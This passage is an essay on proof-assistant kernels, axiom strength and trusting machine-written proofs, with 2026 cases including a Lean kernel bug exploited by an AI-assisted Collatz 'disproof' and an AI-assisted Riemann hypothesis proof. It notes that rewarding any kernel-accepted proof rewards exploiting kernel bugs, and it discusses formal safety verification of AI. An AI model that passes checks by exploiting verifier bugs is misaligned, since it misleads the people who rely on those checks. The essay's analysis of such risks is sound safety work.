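The philosopher Colin McLarty went much further than removing universes by showing that Grothendieck's general tools can be developed in finite-order arithmetic, which combines all the theories Zᵢ. Finite-order arithmetic is about as strong as HOL Light, so the weaker assistants have the axioms needed for Fermat's last theorem. PA may even be enough. Chow points to an argument by the logician Angus Macintyre for replacing the infinite objects in the proof with finite approximations. Chow finds the argument convincing but calls it heuristic, and most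 people would not call the resulting proof elementary.

Harvey Friedman's much more general conjecture, from 1999, is that every theorem published in the *Annals of Mathematics* whose statement involves only finite objects has a proof in elementary function arithmetic (EFA). EFA is far weaker than PA. It has addition, multiplication and exponentiation, with induction only for formulas whose quantifiers are bounded, as in RCA₀*.

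The conjecture does not extend to every well-known finite theorem. The finite form of Ramsey's theorem, which is the Paris–Harrington principle without the condition that the set be large, requires numbers that grow like towers of 2s as the size n of the coloured subsets increases. EFA proves the existence only of numbers within an exponential tower of fixed height, so it cannot prove this theorem for all n, although PA can. The conjecture also sets no limit on the length of proofs, so even if it is correct, the EFA-proof of a famous theorem might be too long to write down, and stronger axioms would still be useful for shortening it.

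### Checkers with proofs of their own correctness

A proof assistant can reason about programs, so it can be used to verify its own kernel, but the second incompleteness theorem limits what it can prove. If a system proved that its kernel accepts every valid proof and never accepts a proof of a contradiction, it would have proved its own consistency, which a consistent system cannot do.

John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, found two ways around this in 2006. Within HOL Light, he proved the correctness of a weaker version of its logic that lacks the axiom of infinity, which is possible because that version has a model in which every type is finite. He then added an axiom to HOL Light that provides a much larger type, and used this stronger system to prove the full logic correct. His model of the kernel left out the rules for making definitions.

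The MetaRocq project has verified a checker for Rocq in Rocq, assuming that every calculation in Rocq's type theory ends. That assumption implies that the theory is consistent, so it serves the same purpose as Harrison's additional axiom.

Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a complete checker for Lean 4 written in Lean. It can check all of mathlib and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than Lean's own kernel. It has accepted all 175,187 modules of the Riemann hypothesis proof, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report. Carneiro has formalized the typing rules and verified parts of the program against them, which exposed a soundness bug in Lean's kernel. The verification is incomplete, and its largest theoretical gap is in the rules for inductive types, the construction that produces Nat and Werner's trees. Lean4Lean implements these rules, but Carneiro has not yet stated precisely which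 of them are safe to add.

In November 2026 the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative stated that two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof (Mint 2026). Lean's public test page, the *Kernel Arena*, lists con-leche as a Lean program and con-ron as a Rust program. In its tests, each rejected 94 of 97 invalid proofs, accepted 144 of 150 valid ones and gave no verdict on the rest, so neither gave a wrong answer. Lean4Lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs but also 7 valid ones.

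Mint does not report the axioms behind the two correctness proofs. The Arena's test files include a large export of Lean proofs named con-leche, which suggests that at least con-leche's correctness proof is a Lean proof. If so, its assumptions depend on what "incorrect" means.

Proving Lean's checker correct could mean proving only that it follows the rules, so that every theorem in a file it accepts has a derivation in Lean's type theory. Lean can prove this without additional axioms, since the statement is about whether a program matches a list of rules. The proof would rule out programming errors in the checker but not a flaw in the rules.

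Mint's account suggests something stronger, because it presents the proofs as an answer to worries about Lean's underlying logic. That would require showing that the checker never accepts a proof of a contradiction. If Lean is consistent, it can prove this in two ways:

- With an additional assumption. For example, the single axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is enough to prove that Lean is consistent. A reader of the correctness proof would then be trusting more than Lean's own logic.
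- With a checker that refuses some valid proofs, such as those that use more than a fixed number of universes. Carneiro states in Rute's thread that ZFC plus eight inaccessible cardinals proves the consistency of Lean with eight universes. Since Lean proves all the arithmetical theorems of that set theory, unrestricted Lean does too. No new axiom is necessary, and a limit of a hundred universes would hardly affect any mathematician.

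In either case, the correctness proof cannot settle doubts about the axioms. If Lean's rules were inconsistent, Lean could prove any checker correct. The proof does help against ordinary coding mistakes, which have caused soundness bugs in Lean 4's kernel. It relies on a correct description of the programming language, and con-ron also needs a link between the Rust code that runs and the formal description of that code.

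A check in a different system would avoid this circularity. Bresolin and Mamino suggest formalizing Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle for set theory. This would give a Lean kernel proved correct in set theory with enough inaccessible cardinals. It could also translate Lean proofs about arithmetic into set theory proofs that Isabelle's kernel can check. Alexander Krauss and Andreas Schropp built a similar translator from Isabelle/HOL to Isabelle/ZF. For Lean, Bresolin and Mamino call the task nontrivial and leave open whether the result would be practical.

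## Two machine-written Lean proofs of 2026: one false, one certified

A kernel can implement a sound theory and still contain a programming error. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid proof that an AI system had helped write, because the kernel lacked one check. In November, several checkers accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person had read in full, and the Lean community certified it as correct.

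### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, the command that stands in for a missing proof, and the kernel accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a small proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, and reported the problem. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later, and a corrected version came out the same day. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from the account the developers later published.

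Since any statement can be proved from a contradiction, the same fault would have allowed an equally acceptable "proof" that the conjecture is true. Kumar's proof is therefore no evidence for or against the conjecture.

The fault was that the kernel left one part of certain complicated type definitions unchecked, so an expression that broke Lean's typing rules could get through. Ordinary Lean files did not trigger the fault, because the elaborator, which prepares definitions for the kernel, makes the missing check itself. The developers classified it as an error in the program, not in Lean's theory, because the theory forbids such expressions.

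Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs whose author may be dishonest. It confirms that a proof establishes the expected statement from permitted axioms. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), comparator did not protect against this fault. An invalid proof can still have the expected statement and use only permitted axioms if the kernel is wrong.

A week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted Kumar's proof. Nanoda makes the check that Lean's kernel lacked, but that version had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept the expression Lean's kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug, and a fix existed.

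Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean's kernel, suggested instead that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

Independent checkers guard well against accidental errors, but less well against a person or an AI system that looks for a different bug in each one. The developers concluded that independent checking still works as long as users keep every checker up to date.

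Checkers can also be less independent than they look. Lean4Lean had the same fault as the official kernel because Carneiro carried over the kernel's treatment of these definitions.

### What the developers changed

On 22 July, three days before Kumar published his proof, the developers fixed a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), exploiting it required hostile code running in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had simpler ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, and the bug did not affect comparator.

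The developers then searched the kernel for similar problems. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel, including the fixes for the bugs that Hulin and Kumar found. Five of the twelve repair soundness bugs, and a sixth repairs a possible one. Two of the five bugs, including Kumar's, could also make comparator accept an invalid proof. The other six changes tighten checks without repairing a known soundness bug.

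In September, Lean 4.34.0 (2026) fixed three more soundness issues, which the developers had found by using AI systems to attack the kernel. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO) also promised to pay for more testing and more independent checkers.

Another proof assistant, Rocq, has had such problems too. In March 2026, researchers using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in its kernel.

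These discoveries make the kernels more reliable, since each bug now has a fix, but they also change how far we can trust an accepted proof. A person who formalizes a theorem by hand is unlikely to stumble on a kernel bug. However, training that rewards an AI system for any proof the kernel accepts rewards exploiting a bug as much as finding a valid proof, so a proof from such a system needs a stricter check.

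### Alpöge's proof

For s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...

Mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a smooth estimate. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, this difference is as small as possible, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian reported in 2021 that a computer had confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so no such calculation can prove it.

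Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), serious work with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began on 6 October. On 15 November, combining several known methods gave the breakthrough, and a day later the argument also covered a generalization.

Alpöge chose the overall approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. In his account, summarized in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Claude then far outpaced him and supplied key steps. He conceded that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them might make no sense.

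He published the proof as a Lean library, along with a four-page note, but no ordinary mathematical paper. The library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

### Checking 17 million lines

The Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement the next day, endorsed by the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, it covers four points: that the formal statement expresses the right problem, that the code compiles, that the theorem the code proves matches the formal statement, and that the proof is valid. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his own checks.

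#### The statement

Lean checks a proof against whatever theorem the file states, so someone has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), predates the proof by more than a year, so nobody could have adapted it to suit the proof. The statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, ..., then the real part of s is 1/2.

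The condition that s is not 1 matters because a formal statement should not depend on arbitrary values. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so mathlib assigns it one. The definition of ζ needs checking too, and mathlib's proofs of familiar facts about it, such as its agreement with the infinite sum, help with this.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Alpöge's theorem is exactly mathlib's statement, and that two independent comparison tools confirmed the match. Sutherland also tested whether other statements equivalent to the hypothesis follow from the proof, according to HeadTopics.

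His log covers five main theorems because the library also proves a generalized Riemann hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions. These functions resemble the zeta function but have a repeating pattern of coefficients. One example is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + ..., whose zeros determine how evenly the odd primes split between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The library does not cover the wider families of L-functions for which mathematicians conjecture the same thing.

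#### Compilation and axioms

All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the code's only direct dependency is mathlib. Dozens of people rebuilt it, according to unwire.hk. One independent rebuild, on a machine without a network connection, reproduced the proof file of more than 61.5 billion bytes byte for byte, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

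A Lean file can compile even if it takes an unproved statement, such as the Riemann hypothesis, as an axiom, so Sutherland had Lean list the axioms the five theorems depend on. The list contained only the three standard ones.

#### Several kernels

The checkers worked on an inert export, a data file that contains the definitions and proofs but no program that could run. This rules out bugs like Hulin's, which need hostile code running beside the kernel. It does not rule out bugs like Kumar's, which survive the export, so the proof also had to pass other kernels. The results in Sutherland's log stood as follows on 22 November:

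| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | each file separately | accepted all 175,187 |
| Lean's kernel | the full export | still running |
| nanoda | the full export | accepted in 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche | the full export | accepted in 3 min 15 s |
| Lean4Lean | each file separately | accepted all 175,187 |

Lean4Lean at first stopped on five files because they exceeded its limit on computation steps, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. *Гипотеза Римана* notes that an end-to-end check was still running. According to Mint, the communities behind the joint statement also used con-ron, which, like con-leche, has a formal proof of its correctness.

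Lean4Lean also accepted the proof, but this is weaker evidence than the other checkers provide, because Lean4Lean shares part of its design with Lean's kernel. An invalid proof would have had to exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, another in nanoda, and gaps in the correctness proofs of con-leche and con-ron. Kumar's proof got past only two checkers, one of them out of date.

### Wrong statement, kernel bug or inconsistent axioms

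A theorem that Lean accepts could still be false for three reasons, and each needs a different safeguard.

The formal statement might not express the intended theorem. No kernel can detect this, so people have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Such mistakes have turned up in collections of competition problems that people translated into Lean, but neither of the 2026 proofs has one. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is relatively easy to check because it is short and rests on definitions that experts had reviewed and used for other theorems. A statement about newly invented objects would be harder to check, because nobody else would have worked with its definitions.

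Kernel bugs have certainly occurred, and Kumar's proof is an example. Independent checkers reduce this risk, and formally verified ones reduce it further.

The axioms themselves might be inconsistent. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, a 1971 ancestor of Lean's, had a universe that contained itself, and Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it. Nobody has found a contradiction in Lean's present theory or in ZFC, and running more checkers would not reveal one, because they all implement the same rules.

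As with Fermat's last theorem, a reader has to assume only that the axioms are consistent, because the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence. Jeffrey Lagarias published a simple one in 2002. Let Hₙ be the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. Lagarias proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every positive whole number n, the sum of the divisors of n is at most

Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) × ln(Hₙ).

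For n = 12 the divisors add up to 28, and the bound is about 28.32. A single n whose divisor sum exceeds its bound would refute the hypothesis.

### Does the length show that no short proof exists?

The 17 million lines are an upper bound on the length of the shortest Lean proof. They give no lower bound, because anyone can make a proof longer by adding unnecessary steps.

No known method gives a useful lower bound on the proof length of such a theorem. Gödel's and Friedman's methods do not apply, because the Riemann hypothesis is neither a statement about its own proofs nor a claim that an enormous number exists. A program would have to check roughly 10^5,097 strings to rule out, by exhaustive search, a formal proof of at most 3,000 symbols (about a page).

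The limited evidence suggests that a much shorter proof exists. On 24 November, Alpöge wrote that the code "is full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up first. Hindustan Times reports that he expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, thinks mathematicians working together could produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000.

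An earlier machine-written proof shrank far more. In October 2026, OpenAI published a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that a few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page. One case is not enough to predict how far Alpöge's proof will shrink, but it shows that the length of a machine's argument can be a poor guide to its difficulty.

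Automatic tidying will probably not be enough. Aryal found that naming every repeated subproof in OpenAI's Lean library would shorten the average proof by only about 8 percent. If Alpöge's library is similar, a large reduction will need better lemmas and definitions, as in Boolos's inference, where one well-chosen set replaced an impossible calculation. Finding them requires understanding the argument. Rubinstein has published a draft exposition to help other mathematicians understand it, and Alpöge has promised to write it out properly.

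### Is machine checking enough?

Few mathematicians seem to doubt that the proof is correct. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medalist, said he was 98 or 99 percent certain. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human yet understands it, according to ENTER.CO. On the first day, Kevin Buzzard wanted to see whether the code compiled, as RMF24's *Czy AI pomogła rozwiązać jedną z największych zagadek matematyki?* reports, and it did.

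The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects reactions from three critics of the proof, none of whom points to an error. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal argued that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible exposition before announcing the result. Radziwiłł said that the question in mathematics is why something is true and that this proof does not answer it at all.

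Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, acknowledged the progress but said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it. He compared the work to strip-mining, which extracts what is valuable and leaves the land barren. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, pairs this remark with a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who measured the success of mathematics by whether it helps people think more clearly.

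Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago also tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge. Using Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, he said Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and had not claimed to have written it in the traditional sense. Calegari expects the real work on the hypothesis to begin now.

How much the missing explanation matters depends on how the theorem will be used. James McKee of Royal Holloway pointed out that many published results that assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis now become theorems. For example, the fast test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976 is guaranteed to give correct answers if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Users of the test need to know only that the hypothesis is true, and a machine-checked proof is enough for that. A mathematician who hopes to extend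 the proof's method to other L-functions learns very little from knowing that a checker accepted the proof.

Conrad's complaint also has a practical side. A mathematician who understands a proof can recognize when the same idea would solve another problem, or when the statement is not quite the one people need, and a proof checker does neither. But releasing the code early gave other people the proof sooner and let them start explaining it.

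### The Clay Institute

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians. A Lean library on a personal website does not meet the first condition, although the institute's board can relax the publication requirements on the advice of its scientific advisers.

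The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic. But he told the BBC that discussions about the prize were continuing and the institute had not made a decision, according to TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor*. He said the rules predate the age of AI. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) adds that any award would have to wait until formal verification is complete.

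On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved. HeadTopics reports that by early December the institute had moved it to a new category, "Active problems". The two-year wait begins only when a qualifying paper appears, so the earliest date for a prize depends on how soon someone can write the proof out for people to read.

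## Accepting a proof from a machine that uses stronger axioms

Anyone who accepts a Lean proof relies on a theory stronger than ZFC, whether or not they have thought about it. To see what this involves, imagine an engineer who trusts ZFC but nothing stronger. An AI system has written a program that controls a heater, and the engineer will install it only with a proof of the following sentence, which we call φ:

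"For every number t, the program's setting after t steps is between 0 and 100."

The AI system gives a one-page proof of φ in the theory S, which is ZFC plus the axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists. A reliable checker has confirmed every step, so φ is a theorem of S. But the engineer has no opinion about inaccessible cardinals and only wants to know whether the program will stay in its range.

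### A consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence

φ is a Π1 sentence, because we can test any t by running the program for t steps. If the program also reads a thermometer, φ has to cover every finite sequence of readings, but we can code these as numbers too. For such a sentence, the engineer does not have to believe the new axiom:

1. Suppose φ is false. Then for some number t, the setting after t steps is outside the range.
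2. S can trace the program for t steps by calculation, so S proves that the setting after t steps is outside the range.
3. S also proves φ, and therefore that the setting after t steps is inside the range. So S is inconsistent.

If S is consistent, any Π1 sentence φ that it proves is true, even if there are no inaccessible cardinals. For example, PA plus the negation of Con(PA) has a false axiom, but all its Π1 theorems are true. Consistency is necessary because an inconsistent theory proves every Π1 sentence, including 0 = 1. Believing all the Π1 theorems of S therefore amounts to believing that S is consistent.

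The argument also works with a time limit. If the setting left the range at step t, the AI system's proof and the trace of t steps would together give a contradiction in S of length at most a fixed power of t plus the length of the proof. A program running at a billion steps a second takes about 10^18 steps in 30 years. To trust it for that long, the engineer needs only the bounded consistency statement Con_S(n) for one very large n.

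The same lemma applies to the Riemann hypothesis. In *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lagarias adapted a criterion of Guy Robin's to get a statement with no undefined constants. A program can calculate the logarithm and the exponential in his inequality only to finitely many decimal places, but enough places would reveal any counterexample.

A reader who trusts ZFC and believes that Lean is consistent can therefore conclude that Alpöge's theorem is true. Lean proves the Riemann hypothesis, so with Lagarias's theorem it also proves the inequality for every n. By the lemma, the inequality is true for every n. Since ZFC proves Lagarias's theorem, the Riemann hypothesis follows.

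### Requirements that need more than consistency

Suppose the engineer also wants to know that a program eventually stops. Let R be a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and stops if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, R runs forever, but ZFC plus the negation of Con(ZFC) is also consistent and proves that R stops. The lemma does not apply because no finite calculation can show that R never stops, so the false theorem does not lead to a contradiction.

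Software engineers call a requirement that something bad never happens a safety property, and a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property. Liveness properties need stronger assumptions about S:

| Requirement | Form | Sufficient assumption about S |
|---|---|---|
| The setting always stays in range | for all t | S is consistent |
| The program eventually stops | there is a t | S proves no false Σ1 sentence |
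| Every alarm eventually gets a response | for all x there is a t | S proves no false Σ1 sentence |
| From some point on, no errors occur | there is a t such that for all later u | S proves no false sentence of this form |

The third row requires no stronger assumption about S than the second. If S proves that every alarm gets a response, then for each particular alarm it proves the Σ1 sentence that this alarm gets a response. If S proves no false Σ1 sentences, they are all true, so every alarm gets a response.

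Adding a deadline to the claim often removes the difficulty. "Every alarm gets a response within a million steps" is a Π1 sentence, since one can test each alarm by running the program for a million steps. Engineers usually want a deadline anyway, because a response that comes too late is useless.

### What the engineer can do

The engineer can ask for a proof in ZFC. Such a proof may not exist, since S proves some Π1 sentences, such as Con(ZFC), that ZFC does not. Even if one exists, no computable function of the S-proof's length always bounds the length of the shortest ZFC proof. The engineer therefore cannot tell from a failed search whether there is no ZFC proof or only one longer than the search covered.

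But an engineer, unlike a mathematician, can change the program to make the proof easier. Suppose the program starts within its limits and checks each new setting before using it, keeping the old one if the new one is outside the limits. Then φ has a short proof by induction on t, even in PA, however complicated the rest of the program is. This works only for requirements that the program can test as it runs. For example, no simple test shows whether an output reveals information about a password.

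One can also accept Con(S) as a new axiom. ZFC can prove the lemma, and it can prove by calculation that the AI system's proof is an S-proof of φ. Adding Con(S) then gives a proof of φ that is at most polynomially longer than the S-proof. An engineer can accept Con(S) and still deny that inaccessible cardinals exist.

A reflection principle for S consists of the axioms "if S proves A, then A" for every sentence A of some kind. By the lemma, reflection for Π1 sentences is equivalent to Con(S). Reflection for Σ1 sentences also covers the second and third rows of the table, and reflection for all arithmetical sentences covers every requirement about programs. Reflection for more kinds of sentence requires the engineer to assume more about S.

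Sometimes a proof that uses an extra axiom can be translated into one that doesn't. Suppose the extra axiom is the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. ZFC neither proves nor refutes it. In 1938, Gödel defined the constructible sets, which satisfy all the axioms of ZFC and the continuum hypothesis. A program can rewrite the proof so that every statement is about constructible sets only, with at most a polynomial increase in length. The constructible sets include the same whole numbers, so the result is a ZFC-proof of the same sentence about the heater. No such translation exists for inaccessible cardinals, because S proves Con(ZFC).

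In other cases a translation exists but is too long to carry out. Gödel–Bernays set theory proves the same sentences about sets as ZFC, but removing the classes from a proof can increase its length to a tower of 2s. The engineer does not need the long proof of φ, because if ZFC is consistent, so is Gödel–Bernays set theory, and the lemma then shows that φ is true.

Finally, the engineer can refuse the program. This avoids any risk from the new axiom, but the program may well be safe. If the alternative is an older program with no proof, refusing may be the more dangerous choice.

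### Löb's theorem

For the engineer, a short ZFC-proof of "ZFC proves φ" is not as good as a ZFC-proof of φ, because inferring φ from it requires the reflection principle for ZFC. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem implies that ZFC cannot prove this principle if ZFC is consistent. The theorem answered Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability.

Löb's theorem applies to theories T of the kind covered by the second incompleteness theorem. If T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T already proves A. We can derive it from the second incompleteness theorem:

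1. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A". Then T plus not-A proves that T does not prove A.
2. If T does not prove A, then T plus not-A is consistent, because a contradiction derived from not-A would give a T-proof of A. T can carry out this argument, so T plus not-A proves its own consistency.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, T plus not-A is inconsistent. So T proves A.

T therefore proves its own reflection principle only for sentences that it already proves. If T proved the principle for every sentence, it would prove 0 = 1. A stronger theory can justify T's theorems. ZFC proves that every theorem of PA is true, and ZFC plus the reflection principle for ZFC justifies the theorems of ZFC, but that larger theory cannot justify its own theorems.

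### Agents that must trust their successors

Here the engineer adds an axiom once. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013), presents a harder version of the problem, in which AI systems approve the construction of very similar systems, which in turn approve others, so that the design repeats like a tile.

Suppose an agent acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to prove in T that all the successor's actions will be safe. It knows that the successor acts only when T proves an action safe. But to conclude from this that the action is safe, it needs T's reflection principle, and by Löb's theorem T proves the relevant instance only if it already proves that action safe. So the agent would have to check each of the successor's actions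 in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor.

The agent could restrict the successor to a weaker theory whose reflection principle is provable in T. The successor would then have to restrict its own successor further, and each generation could justify fewer actions than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They found technical ways around it but wrote that these only partially addressed the underlying puzzles.

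Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, proposed a different rule. A designer could simply program the agent to accept "T proves A" as permission for any action that A permits. This handles the case of an assistant that reports a theorem without its proof. It also handles the case of a T-proof that is astronomically long, although a short proof shows that it exists. But Weaver describes two situations where the rule is not enough:

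- The agent may prove "for every n, T proves A(n)" without being able to prove "for every n, A(n)". Let A(n) say that n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1. T proves that each A(n) is provable. Either n codes no such proof, and a calculation confirms this, or T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could go on to the general statement, it would prove Con(T).
- The agent may prove "A, or T proves A" without being able to prove either part. Either way A ought to be true, but the sentence is neither A nor "T proves A".

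Ignoring all mentions of provability does not work either. PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1". Removing both instances of "PA proves" from the quoted statement leaves "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver instead adds a predicate "is assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. One axiom scheme allows the step from A to "A is assertible", but no axiom allows the reverse. The logic does not assume that a sentence about assertibility is either true or false. The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and in both problem cases it proves that the conclusion the agent needs is assertible. Weaver also shows that if the underlying arithmetical axioms are true, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible.

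This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the agent still cannot conclude that A is true. Someone outside the system has to decide that assertibility is a good enough reason to act. That decision relies on Weaver's assumption that the arithmetical axioms are true, so it requires trust in the agent's designer instead of the agent's theory.

The obstacle also affects formal theories of knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) points out that standard logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that when an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. If the agent can reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows, so the agent knows every sentence, including contradictions. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker sets of axioms that avoid this.

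The latest reply no longer bases trust on proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper studies agents that choose the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy fixes an action for every possible observation. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that modifies the agent itself, because another policy produces the same behaviour without the modification.

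Demski and his coauthors find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes a single choice and never has to trust a later one. Their version for agents that choose one action at a time assumes that the agent's separate choices do not interfere with each other. They call this a bold assumption that the agent's own decisions are good. They describe all the results as mathematical sketches, far from practical use.

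How much the obstacle matters depends on which parts of the system have to change. A commenter on Demski's 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators* preferred research that keeps one level of the system fixed while the rest becomes more powerful. The engineer's checker is such a fixed level and never has to approve its own replacement, so Löb's theorem requires the engineer to add at most one axiom for each new theory.

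### Safety proofs supplied by AI systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose making the engineer's procedure the basis of AI safety. Powerful AI systems would consist only of code that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification, and hardware would run nothing else. George Necula introduced such proof-carrying code in the 1990s. Under the proposal, AI systems would find the algorithms and write the code and the proofs, while people would keep control of the specifications and the proof checker. The checker can be small. The paper cites a 300-line Metamath verifier in Python that checks ZFC proofs in time proportional to their length.

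Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that this is the only path to controllable AI, because a safety property without a proof must be open to violation. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof in it, and to the fact that computers have finitely many states. One can indeed prove any true safety property of such a computer by checking every state. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2^(8 billion) states, so this proof may be far too long to write out. A safety property may therefore be impossible to violate even if it has no proof of practical length.

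For example, take a program that searches for a contradiction in S among all proofs of up to a billion symbols, and sets the heater to 500 if it finds one. The program is safe if S is consistent, so someone who accepts Con(S) has a short proof that it is safe. But any ZFC-proof that the program is safe is essentially a ZFC-proof of Con_S(10^9). If Pudlák's conjecture is right, the length of such proofs grows faster than any polynomial as we replace the billion with larger numbers.

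*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a wider family of approaches with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's surroundings behave. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model, or gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The model can be incomplete, but it should cover every future effect that matters for the specification, if necessary by overestimating what could happen.

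A world model is a different kind of assumption from an inaccessible cardinal. Suppose the engineer wants a proof that the *room* never gets hotter than 30 degrees. If the model leaves out sunlight, the conclusion can be false even though the model is consistent. The Π1 lemma does not help, because no calculation in the theory reproduces the sun's effect on the room. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a related objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

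By the end of 2026, the mathematical part of this programme was working. AI systems were writing long Lean proofs that small independent checkers could verify. Verifying software was further behind. Metz reports in The New York Times that the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, were building AI systems to verify programs in Lean. Experts take years to do this by hand, and the companies hope to reduce that to hours or days. Metz adds that training AI systems for this is harder than for mathematics, because software is messier.

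These companies use Lean, so anyone who relies on their proofs will be in the engineer's position, with a theory that contains more than one inaccessible cardinal.

A mistake in the specification is a more likely cause of failure than the axioms. A program that sets the heater to 50 and never changes it satisfies φ but is useless. Metz notes that someone has to write the specification before an AI system can prove anything, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will happen once people use the software. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about mathematical problems that AI systems translate into formal statements.

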